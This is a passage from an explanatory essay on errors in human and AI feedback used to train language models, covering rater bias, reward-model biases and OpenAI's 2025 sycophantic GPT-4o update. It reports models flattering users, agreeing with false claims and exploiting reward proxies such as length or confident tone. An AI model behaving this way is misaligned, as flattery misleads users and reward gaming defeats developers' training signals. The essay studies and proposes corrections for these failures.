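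A more basic difficulty is deciding whether there is an error at all. The person who walks to work by the longer route A may say, on reflection, that they like the trees and want to keep going that way. Another person who made the same choices may say that they never thought about it and would prefer the shorter route. A misread action is an error whatever the human thinks of it, but a habit may be part of what the human wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that no one can tell from the record of choices whether a habit is an error or a preference. A designer who claims to know the structure of an error has already decided which choices are errors.

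The claim about inference is correct once that decision is made and the record is fixed. It is much less useful for deciding which evidence to collect next, correcting the cause, or predicting what will happen in a new setting.

### How comparisons differ from actions in CIRL

Training language models by RLHF provides a test on real feedback. A reward model learns to predict which of two answers raters will choose, usually with the Boltzmann formula, and further training makes the language model more likely to give high-reward answers.

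In CIRL, one human knows the reward parameters theta, acts to get what they want, and experiences the result. Raters often judge answers on behalf of someone else and bear none of the consequences. They can't demonstrate a better answer than the two they are shown, though the designer knows exactly which options they considered. The developer also combines the judgements of many raters, who may want different things, into a single reward. The evidence below therefore concerns the structure of human error more than the CIRL game itself.

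*PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares human annotators with language models acting as judges. When judging relevance, the models chose whichever answer came first in 17.9% of comparisons and whichever came second in 2.9%. Because this error depends on the order of the answers, a developer can cancel it by showing each pair in both orders. This does not remove a preference for long answers, because an answer's length stays the same in either position.

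### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with users when it should correct them. A common explanation is that raters reward agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this on three sets of human judgements. They took up to 50,000 examples from each set and used a language model to assess how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In a check of 299 answers, this grader matched the majority of three human judges 92% of the time.

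The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

| Data set | Who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
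| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three data sets. Much of the preference for agreement was appropriate because the user was right, so a correction that penalised all agreement would remove good evidence along with bad. For invalid moral claims, the raters in Chatbot Arena strongly favoured agreement, while those in Community Alignment slightly favoured disagreement. The error is thus common among some groups of raters and for some kinds of claim, and absent for others. The data sets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the raters.

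Even a mild bias can have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed an idealised form of training in which the probability of an answer is

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) × exp(η r(y))

π_base is the model before this training, and η is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose the base model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction 62% of the time. The learned reward for agreement is then higher by about 0.5. If all agreeing answers have one reward and all corrections another, the model agrees 29% of the time when η is 1, 65% when η is 4 and 97% when η is 10. If raters favoured corrections instead, the same training would reduce sycophancy.

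The rate at which raters choose agreement doesn't by itself determine whether optimisation increases or reduces agreement. Shapira and colleagues proved that, for weak optimisation, this depends on the sign of the average of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that an agreeing answer beats a correction. Suppose nine agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while a tenth, much worse one loses to it 99% of the time. The average is about −0.09, so very weak optimisation reduces agreement. Stronger optimisation increases it, because the model stops giving the tenth answer and gives the other nine more often.

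They then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Agreement had the higher average reward for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Sampling more answers and keeping the one with the highest reward made sycophancy more frequent on those prompts and rarer on the others. A constant error in the data can therefore do more harm as the system optimises harder.

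Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false claim. In the example with the 62% preference, a penalty of 0.5 would return the agreement rate to the base model's 20%. The calculation depends only on the rewards, so it is the same whatever made raters favour agreement. This is good support for the view that knowing an error's structure is enough to correct it. But the penalty requires a reliable way to recognise false claims and agreement with them, and Shapira and colleagues did not test it in training.

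Shapira and colleagues also propose two reasons for the bias, and the source of the error would matter here. A rater may choose an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, or because the rater holds the same false belief. If shared beliefs are the main cause, raters who judge answers to their own prompts should be more biased than people who judge answers to someone else's. Giving the prompts to different raters would then reduce the error, though it would help less if raters simply liked supportive answers. Shapira and colleagues present this as a conjecture, and the rate of agreement alone is not enough to test it, since both causes can produce the same rate.

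### Errors that enter after the ratings

Some of the reward error does not come from raters. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and compared them with the choices of four reward models and three AI judges.

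The models chose the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%. On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. AI judges chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

The models may have learned these preferences from small imbalances in their training data. When only one of two answers used a list, that answer was labelled as better 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Those answers may also have been better in other ways, so a reward model could learn to reward lists rather than the quality that often accompanied them. If that happened, more careful raters would not fully solve the problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added pairs in which the exaggerated answer was labelled as worse, which lowered disagreement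 with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) found statistically significant sycophancy in all five reward models it tested, although the four newer ones did much better than the oldest. Its simple corrections to a model's internal activations don't work well for this bias, because the direction associated with agreement overlaps with the direction associated with reward.

Instructions to an AI judge can produce the same error without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model with an AI judge, and chose values such as empathy and social harmony that were likely to make the judge favour agreement. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the judge's instructions emphasised these values than when they suppressed them. In a separate test of 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user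 directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. In each case, a developer who saw only the agreeable answers could penalise them. A developer who also knew the source could fix it more directly, such as by rewriting the judge's instructions or moving the profile.

### Length and confident tone

Longer answers often contain more useful detail, which makes a bias towards length hard to measure. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The lawyers chose the better document 66.9% of the time, but the better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons.

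Twelve of the lawyers therefore returned for 300 further judgements. The researchers kept the excellent document from each original pair and generated a version of the weaker document that was longer than the excellent one. The excellent document's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues assumed that length helped the longer document equally in both rounds. If Q is the advantage from everything else and L the advantage from length, then

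0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 and 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

so L is 13.3 percentage points and Q is 7.0. About two thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. Some of that may be a sound preference for fuller analysis, and rewriting the weaker document may have changed its quality. The result shows how strongly length can sway experts, but not how much of its effect is an error.

AI judges don't provide an independent check on human annotators, because they also tend to favour longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE*, when human annotators called a comparison a tie and the AI judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Some judges favoured length slightly less than people did, so a developer who wants to combine them would have to measure each one's length bias.

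Removing one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) identifies sycophancy and expressed confidence as the features most likely to be rewarded more when length is corrected for. A system that can no longer raise its reward by writing more may instead sound more confident or agree more. The paper also cites work in which balancing the data for length made the reward model less accurate overall and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people had good reason to want a longer answer.

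The evidence on confident tone is less direct. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), 1,364 participants answered questions before and after seeing a language model's answers. Their average confidence in their own answers rose from 0.67 to 0.78 when they saw only the model's answer, and from 0.69 to 0.85 when they also saw how confident the model was. Participants did not choose between a confident and a cautious answer, so the experiment makes a shared bias towards confident answers plausible but does not measure it.

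### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

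Offline evaluations before the release generally looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable results. It completed the release on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

The structure of the error helps to explain why the user trials missed it. If people enjoy agreement in the moment, both their ratings during training and their reactions in a trial will favour a sycophantic model. The trial then adds more data with the same bias instead of correcting it. The expert testers were looking for something other than momentary enjoyment, so their doubts were more informative than their small number suggested. The company had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process at the time, and has since said it would add one.

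An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up given during a conversation resembles a choice made with the doughnut in view. A rating given some weeks later, after the user had acted on the advice, might be better evidence of what they wanted. The company's account helps explain how the failure happened, but it doesn't separate the effect of user ratings from those of the other changes, and the company calls it an early assessment.

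### What several teachers can average out

A developer with thousands of raters can remove much of the random error by pooling their judgements. In the original comparisons by Yang and colleagues, a single judgement was right only two thirds of the time. When the researchers pooled the judgements for each task, the resulting order had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended one, where 1 would be perfect. They explain that, with enough raters, pooling finds the intended order if people choose the better document more often than not and their judgements are sufficiently independent.

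The reversed lengths show what happens if the first condition fails. Suppose 101 lawyers judge one pair independently. If each is right 70.3% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right. If each is right 43.7% of the time, the majority is right only about one time in ten, and adding more lawyers lowers that chance further. The 43.7% figure is uncertain, since the confidence interval for the fall in the win rate runs from 11 to 41 points. If the true rate were slightly higher, above 50%, the majority would be more likely right than wrong.

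Shared working conditions could also produce shared errors. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stress or distressing material may change what raters prefer. They have no data on this hypothesis yet, but they distinguish correlated errors from a persistent shift in one direction. Raters whose errors are correlated provide less information than their number suggests. If the correlation between any two raters' errors is 0.1, the average of 1,000 raters is about as precise as that of ten independent ones. Averaging does not remove a persistent shift, even if the raters are fully independent.

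Errors that cancel on average can still distort the inferred size of a preference. Suppose answer A is better by 1, but raters see its advantage as 3 in one mood and −1 in another. If half the judgements come from each mood, A wins 61% of comparisons, and the robot ranks A first but infers an advantage of only 0.45. If three quarters come from the second mood, A wins 44% and the robot ranks it second.

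Checking whether raters agree with one another will not reveal an error they share, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out. It may even increase the error by removing the few raters who don't share it. The guarantee that Shi and colleagues proved for several imperfect sources has the same limit, because adding sources reduces only the random part of the error. Adding raters who differ from the existing ones in the relevant respect is more useful. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend using more representative groups of annotators and checking separately how raters treat valid and invalid claims before training on the data.

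Some disagreement between teachers is not error. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that a single default can't capture every preference among 500 million weekly users. If 60 people in 100 like long answers and 40 like short ones, a system that learns one reward from all of them will give everyone long answers, although nobody made a mistake.
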